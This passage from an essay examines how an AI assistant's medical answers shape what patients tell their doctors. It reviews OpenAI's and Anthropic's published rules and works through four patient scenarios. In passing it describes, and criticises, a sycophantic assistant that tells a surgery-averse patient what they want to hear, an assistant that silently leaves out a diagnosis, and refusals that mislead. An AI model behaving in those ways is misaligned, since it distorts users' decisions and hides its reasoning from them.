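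The guidance on memory is harder to apply. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralising or revealing private information, and should work it in "silently or naturally" when possible. Doing this silently makes sense when the model remembers that a user dislikes long replies. But if it silently shortened an answer because it remembered an appointment, the user would not know to tell it that the appointment had been cancelled.

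OpenAI's rules on medical questions have been more cautious than its general statements about agency. Chen and colleagues report that under the April 2025 version, which was in force during their experiment, models were supposed to provide information but not definitive advice, and to refer users to licensed professionals. For mental health, models were not supposed to diagnose or to recommend specific treatments. OpenAI has revised the document several times since.

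In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) committed to giving people easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information" in products such as ChatGPT. This is one of the Spec's "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged in the current version. Keeping quiet about a possible clot would be hard to reconcile with that commitment.

Other changes concern honesty and independence. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The man's question assumes without support that his breathlessness comes from his heart. A model that questioned this premise would improve the account his doctor later heard, though the rule doesn't mention doctors. The October 2025 version also introduced a rule that discourages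 language likely to make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant, and neither users nor developers can override it.

All of this describes intentions. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's own admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. In its summary, Anthropic says it may also give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific issues, including medical advice. Claude should put these guidelines ahead of more general forms of helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany calls the section on these guidelines "very brief and abstract". The section mentions medical, legal and psychological advice only as an example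 of where Anthropic might draw lines.

Chen and colleagues add that Anthropic has said it designs Claude to acknowledge uncertainty, include disclaimers that suit the context, and direct people to health professionals for personal guidance. Shany also refers to the constitution's commitment to an "epistemic ecosystem of trust", roughly an environment in which people can sensibly rely on what AI tells them. This commitment could be interpreted to cover what doctors and lawyers hear second-hand. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, which suggests that Claude would rely more on its own judgement when someone consults it before an appointment.

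Companies mostly use product statements to assign responsibility. Stillson points out that OpenAI's terms of service exclude diagnosis and treatment from ChatGPT's intended uses. Releasebot records that in November 2026 OpenAI offered developers versions of its models configured for healthcare, with a notice that they "do not replace professional medical judgment". But a model can influence a doctor's judgement without replacing it, just as the family doctor's wrong diagnosis influenced doctors' judgement in the Basel experiment.

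None of these rules and statements covers how an answer affects the judgement of an expert who later sees the user. Several include instructions to send people to a professional, but no guidance on how to avoid misleading that professional.

### Declining, holding back and suggesting an order

If the assistant declines to discuss causes, it keeps its own framing out of the consultation, but the breathless man still brings his. He will probably tell the doctor that his heart failure is back, and he will have no other possibility to mention.

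A refusal can also influence what he believes. Chen and colleagues cite audits that found chatbots give more disclaimers and referrals when symptoms are more urgent. Someone who has noticed this might take a firm "see a doctor" as a sign of danger and a casual one as reassurance. Caution can also affect treatment, as it seems to have done in Sichuan. A developer that chooses silence is as responsible for its effects as it would be for those of an answer.

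The assistant could give its full answer instead of declining, and then suggest an order for the visit: "Start with what happened, including the flight. Let the doctor tell you what she thinks, and then tell her what I suggested." The man can see the reason for this advice and is free to ignore it. He can also bring up a clot himself if the doctor is about to send him home without considering one. If the assistant had kept that possibility from him, it might never come up.

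Openness also makes errors easier to find. A man who reads advice about tomorrow's appointment can reply that he doesn't have one. But if the assistant doesn't mention a clot, neither he nor his doctor can tell whether it chose to leave it out or never considered it.

One way to test a policy is to ask whether it would still work if the assistant explained it to the user. Suggesting an order and offering to wait would both still work. Quietly leaving out a conclusion usually wouldn't, because a user who learned about the omission could ask for the conclusion.

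Suggesting an order may achieve little, since order made no detectable difference to accuracy in Everett and Xu's experiments. The doctor may also first ask the man what he thinks is wrong, and the man should then answer honestly, including where the idea came from. But the suggestion adds only a few sentences to the reply, so even a small benefit could justify it.

### Four cases

The breathless man's case is an emergency, so the assistant should first tell him to go to hospital and then explain why. It shouldn't delay this advice by asking about appointments or offering to save the explanation for later.

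The assistant also shouldn't advise him to avoid the word "clot" at the reception desk. The triage nurse decides how long he waits, and mentioning a clot could get him seen by a doctor sooner. It might also bias the doctor towards a clot, but an unnecessary scan is much less harmful than a missed clot. Looking ahead in this case means giving him a sentence he can say while short of breath: "I can't catch my breath, I was on a long flight on Monday, and my calf hurts."

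Suppose a woman has felt tired for three months and, the evening before she sees her doctor, asks an assistant what is wrong. The assistant should first check for anything that can't wait until morning. If it finds nothing, this is probably the strongest case for holding back an explanation, since she will see an expert within hours and a blood test may soon provide better evidence.

The assistant may also have too little information to give a good answer. Stillson cites a Mass General Brigham study of 21 leading models, published in April 2026. The models reached the right diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given complete information, but failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time when information was incomplete. Newer models may do better, but the woman has no blood results yet, and more careful reasoning can't make up for that.

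An explanation could still improve what she reports. She may be too embarrassed to mention her heavy periods unless she learns that they can cause iron deficiency, which causes tiredness. The assistant could tell her this and let her choose whether to hear its other ideas now or after the appointment. If she wants everything tonight, it should answer fully and suggest that she describe her symptoms first at tomorrow's appointment.

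**No access to an expert.** The parent in Indiana may never see a doctor about the sore throat, so protecting a later doctor's judgement is worth little. The assistant's reply may be the only advice available tonight, and it should cover the likely causes, what to do at home and which signs would justify the forty-minute drive.

Advice about where to seek care can greatly affect what patients choose. Stillson describes a study of patients who used a tool from Ada Health within a large private health network in Portugal. Fewer than a third chose the appropriate kind of care before using the tool, compared with nearly two-thirds afterwards. Physicians designed the tool, so the result may not apply to general chatbots. Stillson, who founded a telemedicine company that competes with those chatbots, cites the study to argue for tools like Ada's.

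The parent may also get a doctor's appointment later in the week. The assistant can suggest writing down when the fever began and how high it rose, which helps the parent tonight and would also help the doctor at the appointment.

**A second opinion on an expert's advice.** Suppose a surgeon has recommended a knee operation, and the patient asks an assistant whether it is necessary. This time the expert's conclusion comes first and may influence the assistant, as the doctors' diagnoses influenced the model in Everett's trial. The assistant could judge more independently by asking for the symptoms and the scan report before hearing the surgeon's recommendation. If the patient has already mentioned the recommendation, the assistant should explain that its agreement adds less than a fresh opinion would.

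A patient who dreads surgery may also want to be told not to have it, and can easily describe the knee in a way that invites that advice. A sycophantic assistant would give it. But an assistant that hid its disagreement with the surgeon to protect the surgeon's authority would defeat the purpose of asking it.

The patient then has two conflicting opinions and little ability to choose between them. Orson Xu told Columbia DBMI that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, but less experienced users may count the explanation as further evidence for the conclusion. The assistant can help by turning its disagreement into a question the surgeon can answer, such as "What would happen if I tried physiotherapy for three months first?" If the patient has already started a treatment, the assistant should usually advise them to ask the doctor before stopping.

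The assistant has to look ahead even earlier when the advice comes from a lawyer, because a warning about losing privilege may come too late once the client has pasted the advice into the chat.
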